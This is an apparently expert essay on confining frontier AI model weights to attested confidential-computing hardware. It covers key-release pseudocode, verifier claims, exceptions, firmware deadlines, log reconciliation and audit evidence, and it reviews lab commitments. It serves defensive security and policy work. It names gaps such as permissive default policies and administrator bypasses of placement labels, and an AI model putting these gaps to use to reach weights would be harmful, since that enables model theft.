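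The table shows how a lab might translate evidence from three kinds of machine, using four of the eight claims.

| Claim | Minimum for restricted weights | Protected GPU server, up to date | Same server with a known firmware flaw | New cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware is genuine and sound | 2 | 2 | 32 | Host 2; accelerators 0 |
| Configuration is approved or has no known weakness | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 | Host 36; accelerators 0 |
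| Only approved programs loaded | 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 | Host 3; accelerators 0 |
| Memory is closed to the host ("runtime-opaque") | 2 | 2 | 2 | Host 32; accelerators 0 |

The value 36 means that some settings that matter for security are not available to the verifier. AWS attestation leaves out the hypervisor's version, so the verifier can report 36 for AWS machines instead of a pass or a failure. The policy specifies how to treat that result for each model.

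A runtime-opaque value of 2 requires encrypted memory that the operating system and the hypervisor cannot read. A value of 32 means that other customers' virtual machines cannot read the memory, but no encryption hides it from the machine's operator. Platform isolation fits 32 better, even if the provider has removed its operators' access by other means.

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs fit neither 2 nor 32 well, because the host cannot access their memory but the memory is not encrypted. If one verifier reported 2 and another reported 32, the same chip would qualify at one site and fail at another. The lab should record how it maps each chip to a value and use that mapping at every site. Voit and colleagues expect verifiers to publish what they evaluate, but their draft does not cover how to prove that a claim is correct.

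A short policy could look like this:

```
default: refuse

release_key(copy, machine):
    require an unexpired listing of machine for copy.model
    require copy.key to match machine.chip_family and machine.site
    require evidence under 5 minutes old

    for each part in (host, every accelerator that will hold weights):
        claims = common claims from that part's verifier
        for each (claim, minimum) in policy[copy.model]:
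            pass if claims[claim] meets minimum
            pass if claim is "hardware", its value is 32,
                    and the repair deadline is still ahead
            pass if an unexpired exception covers
                    this copy, this machine and this claim
            otherwise refuse        # a missing claim also ends here

    log copy, machine, claims and policy version
    release the key
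```

The same code works for every chip family, and the lab can set lower minimums for a less sensitive model. But the code relies on the translations, and a verifier with a bug can report a 2 for a machine that should get a 96. The lab can catch some of these errors by rejecting claims that the hardware could not support. For example, Voit and colleagues note that a machine with only a TPM, a security chip that records start-up measurements, could hardly show that its memory is closed to the host.

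### Refusing keys by default

Trustee denies requests that lack valid evidence from a TEE, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *Attestation*, but its default policy is weaker than a lab might assume. According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, that policy accepts evidence from any real TEE without checking the state of its firmware or software, so a machine with a known flaw could obtain the key.

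Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) explains that Intel's verification service normally issues a signed token even when a machine has failed the customer's policies. The token lists the failures, and the key management service (KMS) has to check for them. In Intel's sample token, the GPU's certificates and signatures are all valid, but one measurement does not match its reference value. A KMS that checked only Intel's signature would still release the key. Customers can set the service to withhold the token unless every policy passes, and a lab should do so.

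The lab also has to check every part of the machine. The sample policies from Confidential Containers check only the processor's status, so a lab that copied them would release keys without checking the GPU. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes a product that keeps the rules for processors and GPUs in separate files, so an engineer could tighten one and forget the other.

Some checks depend on an outside company. In NVIDIA's reference design, *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the lab's verifier can send GPU evidence to NVIDIA's own service to be checked. Intel also sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and returns one combined token. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* presents attestation and key management as part of a design that, by NVIDIA's own assessment, is validated for businesses. If the outside service stops responding, a deny-by-default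 policy will also block sound machines, so the lab needs enough spare servers to wait out the outage.

#### Separate keys

Each chip family at each site should have its own encrypted copy of the weights and its own key, so a lab with four chip families at five sites would have up to 20 keys. Confidential Containers gives a small example, in which one group of secrets goes only to AMD machines and another only to Intel machines.

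With separate keys, a flaw in the checks for one chip family doesn't release the keys for the other families, and a thief who has one site's key also needs the encrypted file from that site. The lab can also disable one site or chip family without stopping the rest. A successful theft is just as serious, because every copy contains the whole model. The protection disappears if the same administrator controls all 20 keys.

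A lab can also keep the KMS disconnected until someone needs a key, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for particularly risky models. That could suit a model that a few researchers use once a week. It would be awkward for a commercial service, because each replacement server needs a key. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly.

#### Two people for each change

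Anyone who can edit the release policy can give themselves the weights, so the lab should require two people to approve a change. NIST calls this control dual authorisation. Thiergart and colleagues apply it especially to operations on the most sensitive models and their keys. At least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft suggests enforcing the rule technically, either by splitting a secret between people or by using software that waits for both approvals.

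NIST advises organisations to consider rotating two-person approval duties to make collusion harder, and to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could endanger the public. A lab could let one person tighten the policy or revoke a key at any hour but require two to loosen any restriction. Intel includes a hash of each policy in its tokens, so the key management service (KMS) can detect a policy that has changed since the two people approved it.

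In the example, the KMS refuses the new cluster because its accelerators provide no claims and its host falls below the minimum on two. The product team asks the lab to lower the minimums. The approvers ask for a list of every machine the change would admit and find that it includes several other clusters as well as the 20 new units. They reject the change and tell the team to request an exception for the new cluster alone.

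Dual authorisation offers little protection when both approvers are honest but rushed. If they approve 30 changes a day without reading them, the second approval only delays each change.

### Keeping jobs off unapproved machines

The scheduler, the software that assigns models to machines, should check that a machine is approved for the restricted model before a key request reaches the KMS. Without this check, the scheduler might keep sending the model to machines that cannot get the key. Each attempt would fail, and the outage would pressure staff to loosen the key policy. The check also gives some protection if somebody loosens that policy by mistake.

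NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes one way to keep weights on approved hardware using Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler. Software inspects the machines and labels those with a suitable GPU and host processor. NVIDIA's components for confidential containers are installed only on labeled machines.

The label "cc.capable" means that a machine can run in confidential mode, but that mode is off by default on the GPUs. A lab should therefore add a second label after a machine has attested with the mode on, and remove it when the attestation expires. The scheduler should treat the second label as a requirement, not a preference.

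In the example, the scheduler can solve the shortage by moving the less sensitive model to the new cluster. The restricted model needs 55 ÷ 0.97, or about 56.7 protected units, which is 11.7 more than it has. The less sensitive model occupies 15 protected units, which do the work of 14.55 unprotected ones, so it takes up 14.55 of the new cluster's 20 units. The restricted model then uses 11.7 of the 15 freed protected units, leaving 3.3, and its weights never reach the new cluster.

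The placement check mainly prevents accidents. A cluster administrator can usually bypass it by editing a label or starting a program directly on a machine. The KMS has to refuse the key in those cases, so different people should administer the placement check and the KMS.

### After a machine has the key

Revoking a key does not remove weights already in memory. A server no longer needs the key once it has loaded the model, and it can keep answering requests for weeks. If servers restart every 30 days on a rolling schedule, and the lab revokes a key but does nothing else, about half of them will still hold the weights 15 days later.

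Short-lived credentials give a thief little time to use a stolen one. Intel's sample token is valid for five minutes, but the data key it unlocks does not expire. The approved program should therefore erase the data key from memory as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and attest again after every restart. If someone may have copied the key, the lab has to encrypt the stored weights again with a new one. A thief who has the old key and a copy of the old encrypted file can still decrypt the weights.

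Running machines should also attest repeatedly, perhaps once a day. This will catch changes in the verifier's assessment, but it will not reveal an intruder who broke into the running program. For example, firmware rated 2 yesterday may be rated 32 today because the manufacturer has announced a flaw. Voit and colleagues allow a lab to track when a verifier's confidence expires, but do not define a mechanism for it.

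A lab could give the program that serves the model a 24-hour lease with each successful attestation. If the program could not renew the lease, it would stop answering, erase the weights and shut down. An attacker who had taken control of the program could disable this, so the lab also needs a way to stop the machine from outside. The provider operating the machine can shut it down. NVIDIA lists the operator's power to terminate workloads as a risk that its design does not remove, but here that power is useful as a backup.

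A hostile provider could refuse to cooperate, or pause the machine with the weights still in memory. A sound TEE would keep them unreadable unless someone found a flaw. On an unprotected accelerator, the weights would be exposed as soon as they arrived.

### Deadlines for flawed firmware

When a manufacturer announces a flaw, the lab needs to set a date after which affected machines get no new keys and a date by which it will stop any that are still running. Without the second date, a busy server could keep the old firmware until its next restart. NIST's controls leave many such values to the organisation. The deadlines in this table are illustrative.

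| Flaw | No new keys after | Stop running machines within |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has stolen a signing key, or is already using the flaw | Immediately | 1 day |
| An attacker who controls the host could use it | 7 days | 7 days |
| An attacker needs physical access, and a fix exists | 30 days | 30 days |
| No fix is coming | 30 days, unless the lab approves the hardware again | 30 days, unless the lab approves the hardware again |

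A week is usually enough time for the technical work. If the lab can take three of its 60 protected units out of service at a time, and updating and restarting each group takes two hours, all 60 will be done in 40 hours. Approving the new reference values and arranging dates with cloud companies will probably take longer. The contracts therefore have to set the deadlines and state that the lab will cut off a provider that misses them.

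In the example, moving the less sensitive model leaves the lab with 3.3 spare protected units, just enough to update three at a time without turning users away. If the lab had used every protected unit to meet demand, each update would have made the shortage worse.

Deadlines work only if machines report their firmware truthfully, so they would not remove a compromised AMD Milan processor. This is another reason to keep Milan processors off the approved hardware list.

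### Exceptions that end

A lab should record each exception in a form the KMS can read. The record should list the copy, the machines, the claim that fails the policy, the reason, an individual owner, the two approvers and an expiry date. When that date passes, the KMS automatically stops releasing keys under the exception. The policy language in Intel's service can compare dates, so a lab could write the expiry date into the rule. Renewal should require a new request and a new explanation of why the problem still exists.

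Suppose demand for the restricted model in the example then rises from 55 to 65. All 60 protected units provide only 58.2, leaving a shortfall of 6.8. The product team requests a 14-day exception for the new cluster.

The approvers look at alternatives first. The less sensitive model leaves 5.45 units free on the new cluster. If a request takes about as much computing on either model, the lab can cover most of the shortfall by sending simpler questions to the less sensitive model. It handles the remaining 1.35 units by making some users wait. The approvers refuse the exception and ask for more protected capacity. As a result, some customers get a weaker model and others get slower answers.

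A lab with a weaker alternative model might have granted the exception. The lab would then have needed a converted copy, a separate key and probably a cap on outgoing traffic. On day 14 the KMS would stop releasing the key, but the servers would still hold the weights. The exception should therefore include a shutdown plan in which the owner stops the servers, has the provider clear the accelerators' memory, deletes the converted copy and closes the inventory entry. These measures would not undo a theft that happened during the 14 days.

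Even with expiry dates, a manager can renew an exception every two weeks for a year. Limiting the total duration would help, as would sending the third request to someone more senior. People may also bypass the exception process, and the lab has to actively look for those cases to find them.

### Deleting a copy

The quickest way to delete an encrypted copy of the weights is to destroy its key, because the file can't be decrypted without it. The lab has to destroy every version of the key, including backups, and check that no other copy it still needs is encrypted with the same key.

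Deleting the encryption key does nothing to unencrypted copies, so the lab has to destroy the unencrypted original separately, along with any backups and temporary files from the conversion to encrypted form. The lab should close a copy's inventory entry only when the stored file and the key are gone and every machine that loaded the copy has restarted. It still has to trust its cloud companies to delete their own backups, and it cannot delete a copy it does not know about.

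### Reconciling the records

Preventive controls will sometimes fail, so the lab also has to check for weights outside approved hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. Guo and Tomlinson argue that occasional audits do not suit AI data centres, where models and storage change constantly, and call for automatic logging in real time.

Logs are more useful when the lab compares them. Each decryption should match a recent attestation, a copy in the inventory and a job in the scheduler's records. A program could check this every hour and report any mismatches.

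| Mismatch | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| A decryption without an attestation | Someone edited the policy or bypassed the verifier; a log entry is missing |
| An attestation from an unlisted machine | A new server that nobody registered; a stolen signing key |
| A running model without a matching decryption | Someone loaded an unencrypted copy |
| A stored copy without an inventory entry | Someone converted or backed up the model outside the approved service |
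| A decryption without a scheduled job | An administrator started the model by hand |

Suppose the comparison finds an unlisted file in the example lab's storage, in the format that the new cluster's chips use. An engineer who expected the exception to be approved had converted the restricted model in advance with the chip maker's tools, and the file had been there, unencrypted, for six days. The lab deletes it, checks who opened it, and treats the case as a possible theft. It also finds out how the engineer obtained readable weights, because the conversion service should have been the only way to get them.

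An administrator who can change all the logs can hide a theft, so the lab should send copies to a system that the administrator does not control. Reconciliation may also miss a forged attestation that uses the identity of a listed machine, because all the records would agree. A second attestation from the same identity in a different place might be the only clue.

### Trying to break the rule

The lab should regularly try to start a restricted model on a forbidden machine. It can use a dummy model with random weights and the same label and key policy as the real one, so that nothing leaks if the model starts. NVIDIA's guide to installing Trustee includes a small version of this test, in which the user uses an ordinary computer to request a secret and the request should be refused.

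NVIDIA's guide distinguishes between a policy denial, which shows that the system works, and a connection error, which shows only that the request never arrived. A lab that counted both as passed tests could go months without testing its policy.

Each test should target one control:

- Ask the scheduler to place the dummy model on an unapproved cluster.
- Start it there by hand, to check that the KMS refuses.
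- Use an approved machine with confidential mode off or with revoked firmware.
- Present valid evidence from a machine that is not on the list.
- Request a key under an exception that expired the day before.

The example lab runs the first two tests on the new cluster before any real model arrives. It repeats them after each change to the policy, the scheduler or the verifiers.

Test frequency matters more as the fleet grows. If a lab with 60 configurations tests one a day in rotation, a faulty check lasts an average of 30 days before a test finds it. Testing all 60 every night cuts the average to half a day. But a test finds only the failures its designers thought of, and staff can learn to recognise the dummy model.

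The lab also has to check its verifier software. NVIDIA's guide warns that a user who downloads a specific release of Trustee still gets the components labeled "latest" unless they change the settings. The guide is for evaluation only, but if a lab made the same mistake in production, its verifiers could change without anyone's approval.

### Useful measures

A few numbers can show whether the controls are working. Each of them can look good while something is wrong.

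| Measure | Target | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decryptions backed by valid evidence | 100% | Forged evidence; copies that never needed the KMS |
| Stored copies found without an inventory entry | 0 | Copies that the search did not reach |
| Age of the oldest open exception | Under 30 days | Exceptions that someone closed and reopened |
| Time from a firmware notice to the last affected machine updated or stopped | Within the deadline | Flaws without a notice |
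| Time from the end of permission to the removal of weights from memory | Under 1 day | Machines that falsely report a shutdown |
| Share of tests refused for the right reason | 100% | Attacks that nobody tested |

A lab should report the number of decryptions that lack valid evidence, not just the percentage that have it, and investigate each one. If 3,988 of 4,000 decryptions in a week have valid evidence, the share is 99.7%, but any of the other 12 could be the theft of a whole model.

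Averages can also hide old exceptions. If nine exceptions have been open for two days and one for 200 days, the median age is two days and the mean is about 22. The oldest exception is most likely to no longer be needed, and its owner may have left the company.

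## What labs have committed to and what outsiders can check

A lab could use all these controls without disclosing them, or announce a rule and not follow it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all made public statements about how well they protect their weights, but none appears to have promised to run them only on confidential-computing hardware. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, so one of the others may have gone further.

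When a lab mentions confidential computing, it may be describing research, a plan, a commitment or a current practice. Outsiders can hold the lab only to its commitments and the practices it reports.

### Anthropic's policy and roadmap

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic introduced this division in version 3.0 (February 2026) and kept it in version 3.4 (effective July). Anthropic itself commits to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", which it described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) when it released Claude Opus 4. These include "a number of noteworthy security controls", and the policy says the specifics may change. Anthropic could keep this commitment with or without protected accelerators.

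The policy mentions RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry. These cover models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and models that automate AI research. Protecting such models would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND's measures for that level include confidential computing, so the recommendation points to it indirectly. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It promises to require something similar in a few situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model.

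Anthropic's page of changes to the policy includes an older, more detailed list from October 2024 of 17 planned security controls (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic calls the descriptions non-binding. The controls include fake model weights to lure intruders, and access to the real weights that is temporary and needs another employee's approval. The list does not include confidential computing, and its item on buying hardware concerns employees' computers. According to the same page, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, which is relevant to the dispute over executives at its cloud providers.

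*Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of past targets, lists seven candidate security projects from February 2026. One was "an analysis of the feasibility of full adoption of confidential compute" throughout the development of a model. That project would have produced only a study, and in April Anthropic chose two others instead, a small-scale imitation of its research under extreme security and a way to prove which weights produced an output.

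In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". It also added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it is building its own sites and deploying more on bare metal (servers without a cloud company's virtual machines). It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. The summary of that goal doesn't mention confidential computing or any type of accelerator, but Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap, so it may have such plans. Even a published goal would not be binding, because under the policy, roadmap goals are "not hard commitments".

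The policy's Risk Reports could create a firmer obligation. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each must describe the security measures that protect its models. Anthropic must then either keep its practice in line with that description or report noteworthy changes. If a Risk Report stated that certain weights ran only in TEEs, dropping that restriction without reporting the change would break Anthropic's policy.

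### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, included "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" among the measures for its top security level, according to elsiejang1. That level was roughly equivalent to RAND's SL5. Google did not announce a TPU system of this kind until TPU 8tx in November 2026. The 2024 entry is therefore better evidence of what Google DeepMind thought its most dangerous future models would need than of how it protected its models at the time.

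Later versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set security levels for particular capabilities. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 2.0, it described these levels as the minimum the whole field should apply and said its own security might exceed them in some respects. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a new "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published on Substack. The new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2.

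RAND lists confidential computing at SL4, so a lab could probably reach Level 2+ without it. The commentary also finds that the framework relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

OpenAI's public wording is broader still. In an undated statement on security for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI says its protections include "hardware-backed security". That phrase could mean an attested accelerator or a security chip that checks a server at start-up. The statement links to OpenAI's 2024 proposal to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, which was a call for research.

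OpenAI commits to assessing the risks of each new model before deployment, and accepts that some models may be incompatible with certain environments. This would allow it to keep its most capable model out of a foreign data centre. But its statement includes no test for which sites qualify, so a partner government cannot tell whether a site must use confidential computing.

### Codes, laws and guidance

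The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific than Anthropic's policy. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should, as appropriate, use confidential computing in attested TEEs to protect unreleased weights while they are in use, and should keep a register of every place where they store weights. They can substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose. The chapter does not require the TEE to include the accelerator, although a TEE on the host processor alone would leave most of the weights exposed.

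This is probably the closest labs have come to a shared commitment on hardware, but "as appropriate" gives them wide discretion. A lab with thousands of TPUs could argue that confidential computing is not appropriate on chips that don't support it. METR (2025) offers a template for safety frameworks, based mainly on this chapter, that a lab could use to state its hardware rule more precisely.

An audit law such as Illinois' SB 315 helps outsiders verify the hardware restriction only if auditors must examine how the lab controls its decryption keys. An auditor who checks whether a lab followed its published safety policy might never examine the accelerators, because the policy may not mention them.

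NIST's guidance covered data in use before it covered AI. Elsiejang1 reviewed NIST's series on hardware-enabled security, which began in 2021, and found that the latest report dealt with TEEs on processors and in virtual machines. None of the reports covered accelerators. NIST had last updated the guidance in February 2023, five months before NVIDIA shipped the first GPU with a TEE. NIST's newer draft on confidential computing in the cloud came out after that review. All this guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

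A 2025 US executive order calls for companies that propose to export American AI systems to include security measures in the package. According to elsiejang1, the programme gives no specific guidance on what those measures should be at the hardware level. A company could apparently propose a data centre abroad without attested accelerators.

### What attestation proves to outsiders

Some AI services, such as Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp, let users check an attestation before they send a prompt. A successful check shows that the machine at the other end is a TEE running a program with a known hash, but not where else the model is running.

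Suppose a lab serves a model from 1,000 attested machines and keeps another copy on an ordinary research server. Every user's check succeeds, because no user ever connects to the research server. Additional users and checks would not show that every copy is always on confidential-computing hardware, because each attestation describes only one machine at one moment.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and it now signs all its internal token traffic. This should help it detect an altered model, but it would not reveal a stolen copy running on the thief's own computers, because Anthropic would never see the outputs.

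Outside reviewers can see more than users can. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, including the hardened TPU platform that runs the models. The review excluded the service's confidential-computing platform, which uses AMD's SEV-SNP. The ten consultants also worked remotely, so they could learn little about who can open a server. The review is useful evidence about one service, but Google may run the same models on many other machines.

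A lab could give outsiders stronger evidence by letting one of them hold a key. In 2025 Anthropic said it was exploring designs in which other parties would validate the trusted code and manage independent keyservers. Such a party could refuse to release keys to unapproved machines and would have its own log of every key it released. However, the lab might still have an unencrypted copy of the weights left over from training, which could be read without a key.

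Outsiders may find it easier to disprove a lab's promise than to confirm it. If a lab claimed that a model ran only on Blackwell GPUs and a cloud company advertised the same model on Trainium, anyone could spot the contradiction. Outsiders would have no similar way to detect a secret copy on a research server.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor has to look for readable copies outside approved hardware, which requires the lab's own records and a test of its systems.

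| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory of copies | Where the lab believes its weights are, including checkpoints and backups | Copies that nobody recorded |
| The key policy and all its past versions | Which machines could have obtained a key on any date, and who approved each change | Access to unencrypted weights |
| The key release logs | Which machines did obtain a key | Deleted entries; forged attestations |
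| Open and expired exceptions | Where the lab suspended its own rule, and for how long | Informal arrangements |
| A witnessed test | Whether the KMS refuses an unapproved machine | Attacks that the auditor did not try |

The auditor needs the policy's history. If an administrator loosened the policy on a Friday evening and restored it on Monday, the current version would look correct, and only the history would show the change. The auditor could then search the release logs for that weekend to find which machines had obtained a key.

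An auditor should have a program check every key release in the logs, because a random sample can easily miss rare violations. If a lab releases 200,000 keys in a year and ten of those releases break the rule, an auditor who examines 500 at random has only about a 2.5% chance of finding any of the ten. Examining 20,000 raises the chance to about 65%.

The auditor should choose the machine and time for the test and give as little warning as possible. Otherwise the lab could prepare one cluster for the visit. The auditor should also confirm that the KMS in the test uses the same policy as the KMS that protects the real weights.

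Records from outside the lab can reveal a copy of the weights that its own logs leave out. Cloud companies' invoices, for example, show how many accelerators of each type the lab rented. If users' requests to a restricted model need 70 units of capacity and the approved hardware can supply only 58.2, at least 11.8 units must be running on other hardware. This check would miss a copy that is in storage or that only a few researchers use.

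AWS's standard terms rule out inspections by customers, so an auditor would have to rely on AWS's account of who can open the servers. The lab could try to negotiate an inspection, but a small customer would probably fail.

Experts consider such audits important, and standard methods for them are still under development. More than 20 leaders and specialists surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among areas of work, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to labs, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that market. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

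### Secrecy and confidential review

Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap mainly to protect its intellectual property and to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". The second reason applies strongly to a hardware rule. An attacker could use a list of open exceptions to choose which site to try first, and a list of approved firmware to see which known flaws might still work.

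These risks justify keeping the details secret, but they are a weaker reason to hide whether the rule exists. An attacker learns little from a statement that a lab confines certain weights to attested accelerators, or that an auditor found two expired exceptions still in use last year.

The usual reply to the secrecy argument is that an auditor can see the details in confidence. Anthropic already shares its unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, and its policy requires it to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them. An outside auditor with a confidentiality agreement would add few readers. The auditor's notes would still be worth stealing, so the auditor should read the most sensitive records at the lab and leave them there.

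Anthropic's policy similarly provides for external review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, then publish their own assessment, including whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. But the policy requires a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version also omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request a review at other times.

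This review could easily miss a broken hardware rule. The reviewers receive a report and can ask questions, but the policy does not guarantee them the key logs or a test. They are also chosen for their experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities, and may not know how to check an attestation policy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a separate review of whether it followed its procedures, but that review does not cover whether the results were good.

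Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside evaluators usually have. It set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to publish a proposal on how governments can support this, including what access evaluators need and how to fund them. An embedded evaluator could watch for exceptions and policy changes throughout the year if its access includes the key management service.
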